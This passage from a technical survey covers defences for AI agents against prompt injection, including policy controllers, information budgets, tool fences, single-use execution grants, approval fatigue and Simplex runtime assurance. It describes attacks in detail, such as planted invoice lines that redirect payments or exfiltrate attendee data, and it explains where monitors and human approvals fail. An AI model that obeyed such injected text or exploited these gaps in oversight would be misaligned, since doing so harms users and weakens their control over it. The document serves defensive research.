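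| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 83.9% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 82.4% | 0.0% |

With Sonnet 4.5, no attack in this benchmark succeeded even without a defence, so CaMeL and FIDES had no successful attacks to prevent, and the model completed many fewer tasks with them. Their value is in stopping attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparisons in which the protected agent must finish without help. Real products often ask the user before every consequential action, so a fair comparison should also count approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, adds a planner to FIDES that accounts for the labels and rules. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

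Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who misses a planted eleventh job endorses that one too.

### When the plan depends on the text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains, as with "Send my three latest emails to a colleague." "Handle the requests in Jane's email" is data-dependent, because nobody can list the actions before reading the email. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, so the benchmark makes systems that plan before reading the data look more capable than they are. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences can't support data-dependent tasks.

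In *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that operates websites plans again after each step. The system masks the untrusted parts of the page, and the planner writes a small program for the next action only. If the job is to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, the review can supply the text but can't redirect it to the Title field. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the version of CaMeL for computer use. The tests included no attacks, so the argument for its security relies on the design and on correct masking.

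Another way is to restrict what other agents can tell the planner. In Mallick, Rose and colleagues' *Kaer* (2026), an agent that fails at its task picks the reason from a fixed list, and the planner never receives its free-text explanation. The planner then repairs the plan with a fixed set of operations, and the new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attack trials, compared with 35.0% for Magentic-One, a system with no such defence. Kaer still passes agents' ordinary results along unchecked, and most of the successful attacks came through those results.

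Both designs rely on small, fixed answers, as FIDES does. FIDES can mark one answer as carrying a single bit, but it doesn't add up the bits over a whole task. An attacker who influences forty yes-or-no answers may have a great deal of control.

### Trident and the caterer's invoice

*Trident* was built for data-dependent tasks and does count the bits. In its main example, the user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from the caterer for a team event, with an invoice and a few other requests. The user asks the agent to handle the caterer's requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done.

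An attacker has added two lines to the email. One says the caterer's bank details have changed and gives a new account. The other asks for the list of attendees, including their dietary and access needs, to be sent to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read both lines alongside the real requests and might well act on them.

Trident divides the work among three models:

- The **planner** chooses actions and never reads untrusted text.
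- The **reader** reads untrusted text and has no tools.
- The **policy writer** drafts rules from the user's request, the company's policy and the tool descriptions. It finishes before the agent opens the email, and it never receives the planner's proposals.

A deterministic controller checks everything the three models produce. It applies three layers of policy, and an ordinary proposal must pass them all.

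| Layer | Who writes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root policy | An administrator, before deployment | Payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file (Panera, Starbucks and Dunkin Donuts); email within the company and to those vendors' contacts |
| Task ceiling | The policy writer, from the user's request | One payment, and email to Jane and one vendor contact |
| Task policy | The policy writer; the controller fills in details later | At first, reading Jane's email and replying to her |

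The root policy has to cover every office task, so on its own it would allow a second payment or let the agent send the attendee list to the whole company. The ceiling removes most of that freedom. Before the task starts, a solver checks that the task policy allows no action or sequence of actions outside the ceiling, and that the ceiling allows none outside the root policy.

The task policy can't name the payee yet, because that information is in the email. Trident handles this with templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in later. The administrator writes the templates, and the policy writer can select or narrow them but can't create new ones. The payment template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from a vendor record on file. A second template permits one email to the contact on the same record.

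The run then goes as follows:

1. The planner proposes reading Jane's email. The controller stores the text and gives the planner a handle, a name that stands for the sealed contents.
2. The planner sends the reader a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice, which of the three vendors sent it, what the amount is, and how to reply. The planner receives the first two answers, and the amount and the reply stay sealed.
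3. The planner looks up Panera in the vendor records, and the controller fills in both templates from that record.
4. The planner proposes paying the sealed amount to Panera's account. The controller checks the amount against the cap and admits the payment, which uses up the template.
5. The planner sends the sealed reply to the caterer and tells Jane that the job is done.

Both attacks fail. The new bank account comes from the email, not a vendor record, so the root policy forbids paying it. The outside address isn't on any record either. The controller blocks both without asking the user, so a tired user can't approve them by mistake.

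The attacker can still do some harm. A false answer in step 2 could send the payment to Starbucks. A false invoice could raise the amount to $5,000, although the money would go to Panera. The amount has no trusted source, so the controller can only cap it. If the user had written "at most $2,500", the policy writer could have lowered the cap.

When a proposal fits the root policy but not the narrower layers, such as a second payment to Panera for a small damage fee, the controller asks the user about that exact call. It doesn't ask the policy writer for a new rule, because the planner's requests may already reflect what the attacker wrote. This is how Trident avoids the weakness in Progent's policy updates.

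### Counting what the planner learns

The administrator gives each task two budgets, measured in bits. The influence budget, β, covers answers about untrusted data. An answer with k possible values uses log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit and a choice among three vendors uses about 1.58. The feedback budget, σ, covers signals such as a failed query or a refused call, each of which uses 1 bit if hidden data could have affected it. Sealed values don't count against either budget, because the planner never learns them. The controller withholds any answer that would exceed the remaining budget.

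*Trident* proves that, if everything else stays the same, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) traces. A trace is the sequence of proposals, replies and executed calls, without the contents of sealed values. Suppose the planner receives three yes-or-no answers and one choice among eight categories. The answers count as 3 bits and the choice as log₂ 8 = 3 bits, for a total of 6. If no feedback adds to this total, the attacker can select among at most 2⁶ = 64 traces, whatever the email says.

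The proof treats a run as a tree. Each reply with d possible values creates d branches and uses at least log₂ d bits. The number of branches is therefore at most 2 to the power of the number of bits used. If both budgets are zero, the tree has only one branch, so the email can't change the trace.

The bound limits the number of possible traces, not the harm each can do. A single bit can be enough to cause harm if it decides between two actions and the policy permits a harmful one, as in branch steering. The number of traces also doubles with each bit. In tests on data-dependent tasks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model. The low ends of those ranges together allow about 17 million traces, and the high ends allow about 69 billion. With that many traces, the bound is a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve, and safety depends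 on whether the policy excludes the harmful ones.

### Results on tasks that require replanning

Because AgentDojo contains so few data-dependent tasks, the researchers wrote ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In two of them, the request specifies every action. In 40, the request sets some limits and leaves the rest to the text, as with the caterer. In the other three, the request specifies only where to look. Every task has an injection inside the text that the agent must read. With two attacker goals and four styles of injection per task, each repetition has 360 attacked runs.

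Trident completed between 54.2% and 74.2% of tasks under attack, depending on which of four models it used. The comparison with all the other defences covers two of those models. These figures again apply only if someone grants every request for approval.

| Defence | GPT-4.1: tasks completed | GPT-4.1: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
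|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 55.7% | 7.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES did badly here because, as their designs suggest, they blocked calls that depended on untrusted data even when those calls contained nothing from the attacker. CaMeL's policy did this in 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1.

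FIDES with approvals beat Trident on Sonnet 4.5. Its lead came from 18 tasks in which the actions to take depend on the text. However, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those Sonnet 4.5 runs, and after that the user's judgement was the only protection. In Trident, an approved call must still pass the root policy.

Trident requested approval 0.91 to 1.25 times per attacked run. FIDES requested it 1.19 and 1.46 times with the two models above, and Progent 1.17 to 3.29 times across all four models. When the user would grant at most one request, Trident completed 48.1% to 59.2% of tasks.

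No attack succeeded against Trident when the researchers assumed the user would reject every approval request that showed the attacker's call, but no real users took part. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed such a call, so a real user would get used to saying yes. If that user approved one in ten of the requests that showed an attacker's call, at most 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded.

The researchers also tested Trident against attacks designed specifically for it. The most effective attack presented the attacker's account or address as a correction to an action the user had asked for. It succeeded in 10.0% of runs when every approval request was granted, and each success required approval of a request that showed the attacker's call. An attack meant to overwhelm the user with approval requests didn't increase the number of requests.

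The researchers set the budgets too high to take effect, so the protection in these results came from the policies, approvals and sealing the text. In a later calculation with GPT-4.1, a limit of 32 bits on each budget would have reduced successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1% and completed tasks from 54.2% to 49.0%.

In a sample of 48 failed Trident runs, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool in 27, and only one run failed because it needed text that Trident keeps sealed. More capable models should therefore complete more tasks. The researchers avoided the newest models because they resist the standard injections, which would have made the defences hard to compare. A run with Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most $0.045 without a defence.

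### What the proofs assume

A computer has checked Trident's proofs in Lean. They cover a mathematical model of the controller, and the researchers separately verified selected parts of its Python code. Besides complete mediation, a fixed root policy and trustworthy human approval, the proofs assume the following:

- The planner gets no information by unmonitored routes, such as timing.
- Each tool declares correctly what it reads and changes, and which of its outputs an attacker could influence.
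- The controller carries those dependencies over to everything derived from the data, and treats anything of unknown origin as untrusted.
- The solver makes no false claims.
- Calls run one at a time, and every admitted call succeeds.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet. If the agent searches for emails that mention an invoice, an attacker can write an email that matches the search, and so choose which sender the planner learns about. A developer might miss this and declare the sender's address trusted because the mail server records it reliably. Someone has to notice such connections for every tool. The last assumption is also optimistic, since a real payment service sometimes times out.

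The guarantees also differ in which compromises they cover. CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planner is on the user's side and that only the data is hostile. Trident's policy guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but its bound on traces helps less against a hostile planner. The bound limits how far an email can change the plan, but a hostile planner can try anything the policy permits without an email's influence, and the budgets don't restrict it.

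### "Do what this email says"

*Trident* says that for a request such as "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants. Suppose Jane forwards an email from the caterer that contains a request for the attendee list. The caterer may have written that request because they need the list, or an attacker may have inserted it. The user's request and the email's text are the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on these must make the same decision in both and be wrong in one.

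A better model doesn't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the user's request or the email. It might be in a record of what the caterer ordered, or in the user's memory. Without it, the system can only refuse the consequential actions or ask the user. Asking helps only if the user can find out the truth, perhaps by phoning the caterer. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded against Trident when someone granted every request.

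The user can often avoid the problem by making a more specific request. For example, "Pay the caterer's invoice for last week's event, up to $2,500" gives the policy writer an action, a payee and a limit that no email can change.

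## Granting and withdrawing authority during a task

A request such as "Pay the caterer's invoice, up to $2,500" limits the task as a whole, but its steps need different permissions. The agent doesn't need to be able to pay anyone while it reads the email. Once it has the details, it needs to make one payment and no longer needs the inbox. With one fixed set of permissions, the agent either can pay while it is reading a stranger's text or can't pay at all. The company can instead grant authority when a step needs it and withdraw it when the agent is about to read something dangerous.

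### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone else. The textbook case is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler has permission to write to a billing file that its customers can't change. When a customer asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, it overwrites the bills. The operating system allows this because the compiler itself has permission.

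An agent that reads email can easily become a confused deputy, because a stranger's email can prompt it to send a request to a bank, and the bank checks the agent's rights, not the stranger's.

Capabilities address this by combining the name of an object with the right to use it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as a protected token that identifies an object and what its holder may do with it. The customer would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and has no token for the billing file. Similarly, a controller can give an agent a capability for one payment to the caterer instead of a general right to pay. An email that mentions another account gives the agent no right to pay it.

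The timing of granting and withdrawing authority still matters, because a hostile email can cause an agent to send out a secret it has read, even if access to the secret and the ability to send messages were each harmless alone.

### When to withdraw a tool

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works out when a controller has to take tools away from an agent. The agents follow a fixed plan, which a trusted planner writes from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model carries out the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email, and may obey an instruction in the email by requesting a tool call outside the plan.

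Some agents are meant to disclose information, so a ban on every disclosure would be too strict. Dongol's example is an assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The proposed standard compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controller, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

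To make this exact, take two runs, r₁ and r₂, that start with different secrets. They leak the difference if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

where Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker observes. For every such pair, the reference agent must have two runs with the same secrets that also leak. The attacker may send the reference agent something different, as long as it is the same in both of its runs.

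Suppose an attacker's email reads "send your calendar" and the assistant sends it. A genuine meeting request would have obtained the same calendar, so the injection leaks nothing extra. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password-reset code from another task, the assistant fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

The basic definition can be too permissive. For example, a reference agent might only tell the attacker whether a guess at a secret is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still passes, because for any two possible secrets, some guess to the reference agent would have told them apart. Dongol adds a stricter, "uniform" version that rejects this case.

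The main theorem concerns a simple defence called a fence. The controller keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the controller applies

C ← C \ R

which removes every tool in R, the set of tools an injected instruction could call. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email tells it to fetch a web address that contains the account number. The model can still request the fetch, but the controller refuses it.

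Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, in the uniform sense too, under these conditions:

- Nothing gives the agent back a tool in R.
- Each injected instruction produces a single call.
- The model's decision to obey doesn't depend on a secret or on the controller's answers.
- Every call and every untrusted read goes through the controller, and the attacker can't observe refusals.
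- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and compares only runs with the same number of messages between reads.
- The run ends, or the model at least can't go on obeying injections forever.

The proof pairs each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the model makes an injected call, the controller silently refuses it and the reference agent waits. All other steps are identical, so the attacker observes the same things in both runs. The proof checker Isabelle has verified the theorem and verdicts on 25 small example agents.

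Tool restrictions must take effect no later than the first read of untrusted data. Three of the examples show why, since in each the plan itself makes a separate call to lock the Send tool.

| When the plan locks Send | What an injected call can leak |
|---|---|
| After it reads the email and then a secret | The secret, in the gap before the lock |
| After it reads the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
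| Before it reads the email | Nothing |

An automatic fence has no gap, because the controller removes the tools as part of the read.

An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new email. If the controller restores them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can still follow instructions in that email. The controller can safely restore the tools only in a fresh session that clears everything the model has retained, including any long-term memory.

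The theorem doesn't measure usefulness. An agent that loses Send can't reply to an email even when its task requires it, and the comparison doesn't reflect this because the reference agent loses Send too. Even a controller that refuses everything would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also covers only leaks. An instruction to pay a fraudster may disclose nothing, so the proof doesn't address it, although a fence around the payment tool would block the payment.

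The theorem's largest exclusion is agents whose model chooses every call, including ordinary assistants and coding agents. They have no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The theorem also assumes the planner is trustworthy, so it gives no protection against a hostile one.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approval lets an agent use a tool after the agent has read untrusted text. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If her approval permits the next use of Send, whatever the message, the model can follow instructions injected in the email after she approves the reply but before it is sent. The model then sends Alice's private data to the attacker, which uses up the approval, so her reply never goes out. A limit of one message per task has the same weakness, because an injected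 call can use up the limit first.

If Alice approves the exact message and recipient, an injected call succeeds only if it is identical to her reply, so the attacker receives only what she approved. A tiny leak remains if the attacker can see when messages arrive. When the private data happens to equal the reply, the injected copy arrives one step early, which reveals the match.

### The life of an execution grant

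To enforce approval of an exact call, the service that carries it out needs an execution grant it can verify. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues, at the security company Havenlon, published a profile of what such grants should guarantee. Tong and colleagues built AID-Guard, which follows an action further, until its outcome is known. For the €4,200 invoice, the process has five steps:

1. **Fix the proposal.** Every field that affects the payment gets one value, and the controller computes a fingerprint of the whole. A proposal whose payee is still open doesn't qualify, and any later change makes a new proposal.
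2. **Check the policy.** In the profile, a root policy and an everyday operational policy must both permit the payment. The operational policy can add requirements but can't remove any. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence leads to refusal.
3. **Issue the grant.** The controller records its decision and the policy versions behind it, then issues a separate grant with an expiry time. AID-Guard signs the grant and ties it to a key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.
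4. **Use it once.** The payment service compares the fingerprints and checks that the policy and evidence still hold. It marks the grant as used and makes the payment in one indivisible step.
5. **Record the outcome.** An approval is no proof that the money moved, so the result needs its own record. AID-Guard reports a missing record as incomplete and never takes it as evidence that nothing happened.

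The fourth step protects against replay, in which someone submits a valid grant twice. The service has to record which grants it has honoured, because a copy has the same valid signature and serial number as the original. In the profile, a grant starts as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final.

The same record determines the outcome when a payment and a revocation happen at nearly the same time. If the revocation reaches the record first, the payment fails. If the payment does, the revocation has no effect. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. Another 100 races between use and revocation all ended in a valid state. The test program handled only one type of transfer and kept its records in memory, so the tests didn't cover restarts or records spread over several machines.

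A grant can also authorize the wrong action. In an example from *CONTINUITY*, a controller approves a payment to a merchant's nickname, and another program, an adapter, looks up the bank account. A compromised adapter can substitute the attacker's account. If the system issues the grant after the substitution, the grant matches the attacker's payment. *CONTINUITY* therefore requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the nickname to the account. It is safer still for the controller to approve the account number itself, as it does with the €4,200 invoice.

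### When the reply never arrives

A crash or a lost connection can leave the agent unable to tell whether a payment happened. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If the controller declares the payment a failure and issues a new grant, the delayed original request may still arrive. Tong and colleagues therefore treat the grant as in use until the payment service confirms whether the payment happened.

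AID-Guard first queries the payment service for the result. If the payment went through, AID-Guard records that. If the service confirms that nothing happened and that it will reject the original request if it arrives late, AID-Guard frees the reserved payment or transfers it to one replacement grant. Without that confirmation, AID-Guard allows neither a retry nor a replacement, and an operator has to find out what happened.

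This works only with services that can recognize a repeated request and return the first result, and can also cancel a request permanently. Services usually recognize repeats by a label called an idempotency key. The email service Resend stores these keys for 24 hours, so the protection against repeated requests lasts no longer than that.

Tong and colleagues tested the design with Resend and with the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 main Stripe trials ended as predicted. In 40 further sequences, 30 with Stripe and 10 with Resend, they cancelled a request and sent one replacement, with no duplicates. They also sent Stripe a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment 30 times. The cancellation took effect every time, so these trials did not test what happens when the payment goes through first. After each of ten deliberate crashes, the system did not issue a replacement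 until it had confirmed the cancellation with Stripe.

They also tested whether AID-Guard adds anything to defences that check proposals. They took actions from an unprotected agent and from agents protected by CaMeL, Progent or Spotlighting (which marks untrusted text for the model), then attacked those actions at the execution stage, for example by changing the request after its approval. Without AID-Guard, 12 of the 20 attacks caused an unsafe action, 4 caused a duplicate, and the service itself rejected 4. With AID-Guard, none succeeded. The other defences weren't designed for the execution stage, so the result supports combining them with AID-Guard but doesn't rank them.

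Exact, single-use grants make the agent less useful. In 33 of the 38 ordinary tasks that failed only with AID-Guard, the agent had called an approved function with parameters that had not been approved. Tong and colleagues then tried a looser form that approved a type of call for up to three uses. Completed tasks rose from 12 to 22 out of 48 with one model and from 17 to 26 with the other. No attack succeeded in any variant, but this is weak evidence that the looser form is safe, because only 8 of 288 attacks had succeeded without protection in the earlier tests. Like Dongol's tool approval, the looser form lets the model choose some parameters.

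The prototype is also slow. A typical protected action took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without protection.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents. The basic rule is that a sub-agent's authority must be a subset of its parent's. The coding agents in Li and colleagues' tests satisfied this rule only trivially, by giving sub-agents the same write access they had themselves. *CONTINUITY* adds that the chain of authority must start from a signed grant by a recognized issuer. Otherwise, a component could claim broad authority for itself, and agents further down the chain could still have too much even if each step passed on a little less.

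A service can enforce the rule only if it can establish which agent is calling and on whose behalf. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) set out NIST's plan for a project on this problem. Their draft consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need, and how to connect an agent's identity to the person who approved its action. They propose building on existing standards, such as OAuth for issuing access tokens and SPIFFE for giving running programs cryptographic identities. The first phase would cover agents within an enterprise but not those from untrusted outside sources.

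Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, explains what the OAuth standards already provide. One extension exchanges a broad token for a narrower one and can record who is acting for whom. Another, DPoP, ties a token to a key, so a thief can't use the token without the key. But DPoP's proof covers only the type of request and the web address, not the request's contents, such as the amount and payee. The software that calls the tools therefore has to freeze the complete request, have it checked, and send exactly that request.

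### Capabilities that only shrink

Cloudflare's central rule is that an agent can lose capabilities during a task but never gain them. When a task starts, the controller limits the agent's capabilities based on an approved template and the rights of the person or system that started the task. Reading protected data then removes capabilities for the whole task, including any sub-agents, and neither the agent nor a person can restore them. Work that needs more authority requires a newly authorized task in a fresh environment.

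Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. For ten minutes, it may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open support cases with the processor, and post a summary to the finance team:

1. The agent fetches the report. The controller classifies it as protected and holds it back from the model.
2. The controller removes access to the processor, including support cases. It releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one doesn't answer, the report stays blocked.
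3. The agent reads the ledgers. One contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
4. The agent tries to open the case, and the controller refuses, although the original ceiling allowed it.
5. The agent posts its summary, which can contain only a status and some totals. A free-text field would have given the data another way out.

Dongol's fence closes when the agent reads something an attacker may have written, whereas Cloudflare's restrictions begin when the agent reads something secret. Dongol's second locking example shows the risk of waiting until the agent reads a secret, since an injected call can leak whatever is already in memory. Silverlock's design addresses this risk by classifying the agent's memory and inputs at the start, and a task with unclassified inputs either begins with restricted capabilities or doesn't begin.

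Someone still has to set the maximum permissions for a task. The design compares each template with records of past runs and proposes removing unused permissions or adding ones whose absence keeps causing failures. A policy owner decides whether to accept these proposals, and changes apply only to future tasks. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so refusals alone are poor evidence that a template is too restrictive.

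Silverlock describes agents shared by several people as an unsolved problem. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent summarizes a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, the agent's answer could leak the figures. Restricting the agent to data that both people may see is safe but makes it much less useful.

### Approval fatigue

All these designs leave some decisions to people, who approve nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users accept 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But in an Anthropic test that Hyrax describes in a blog post, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a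 model that reviews commands automatically, stopped 89% of the same commands throughout. Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier, so an independent test would be valuable.

The testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had time to tire, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Prompts may also tell people too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and file systems, and user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those 105, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, such as a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time.

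One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, which confines what commands can reach, cut prompts by 84%. But setting one up takes work, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring. Another option is to ask users to approve whole plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. Some of those rejections probably concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans.

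Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model passed to them. A third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

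The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on every action and 53.9% for the group with the model. The people with rules had chosen "ask" 114 times out of 140, which postponed the decision, and when the prompts came they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan's study can't establish the reason. A rule reduces the burden safely only if it decides the action in advance, as "never" does.

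Better information may help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. In their main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to someone who doesn't know its history.

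| What the prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and links to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them may have helped further, but the statistical range was also consistent with no effect. Each person made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful, so the study doesn't show how people would do after hundreds of harmless prompts.

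Dongol's auditor example also shows a limit of approving exact calls. The reply Alice approves counts as trusted, and the proof ensures that the agent sends nothing else. If the agent drafted that reply under an attacker's influence and Alice didn't notice, the controller will still send the attacker's message.

A controller can refuse some of these requests without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions itself, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

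## Local controllers in robots and industrial plants

Physical systems often have a local controller at the equipment that can replace a bad command with a safe one. This is useful because a machine keeps moving, heating or cooling while the controller checks a command, and blocking the command can itself cause harm, whereas blocking a payment leaves the money where it is.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google separated an AI's proposals from their execution in its data centres. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence options and chose the most efficient of those that met its safety constraints. The system then checked the chosen settings against limits written by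 the data centre's operators. The local control system at the data centre also checked them against its own limits before applying them.

The local check matters most if someone takes over the cloud service. The attacker could skip the first check, but the local system would reject any setting outside its limits. The attacker could still choose the worst settings within those limits, or change many plants at once in a way that no single plant's limits would block. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returned smoothly to conventional automatic rules.

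Cooling efficiency improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months, compared with the plants' earlier performance. Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some of the possible savings. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system refused a setting, and they describe no test with a hostile planner. The figures are evidence that an AI can save energy within fixed limits, but they don't measure how well those limits would contain an attack.

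### The Simplex design

Cooling changes slowly enough for a check every five minutes, but aircraft need much faster checks. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor overrides an unverified controller before the physical system becomes unsafe. The unverified controller can be a person, as in the F-16, or an AI. The best-known version, called Simplex, has three parts:

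- The **planner** proposes commands. Control engineers call it the advanced or high-performance controller, and nobody has verified it.
- The **backup** is a simpler program that engineers have verified. It may be able to do little more than stop the vehicle or hold it steady.
- The **monitor** passes on the planner's command as long as the backup could still recover afterwards. Otherwise, it switches to the backup.

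The monitor and the backup form the local controller. Their guarantee holds whatever the planner proposes, even if the planner is faulty or hostile, so engineers don't have to repeat the verification when someone updates the planner. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the planner, and treat runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

The switching rule depends on a distinction between allowed and safe states. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't safe because no available action can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the system in allowed states from then on.

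### When the backup has to take over

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 m/s. The planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the backup can brake at 5 m/s². If the monitor admits the proposal, it can't intervene until the next check, so the vehicle needs room to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then stop:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

Here v is the speed, a the proposed acceleration, t the time to the next check and b the braking rate. The vehicle covers 1.01 m while accelerating and reaches 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.2² / 10, or 10.40 m. The total is about 11.4 m, so the monitor should switch to the backup if the wall is closer than that.

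A monitor that checked only the current speed would wrongly allow the acceleration at 11 m from the wall, because stopping from 10 m/s takes 10 m. At the next check, the vehicle would have 9.99 m left but need 10.40 m to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at about 2 m/s.

Looking ahead takes computing time, and real systems sometimes skip this step. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex controller for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A small neural network was the planner, and the control program ran every 4 milliseconds. The monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. It switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when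 the index fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from flipping back and forth.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting the next state, because one bad command could push the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. They left the prediction out to save time. Their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. This is reasonable evidence that the omission is safe with a faulty planner, but weaker evidence that it is safe with a hostile one, which could wait until the pendulum nears the edge of the region to send its worst command.

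### When nobody has verified the backup

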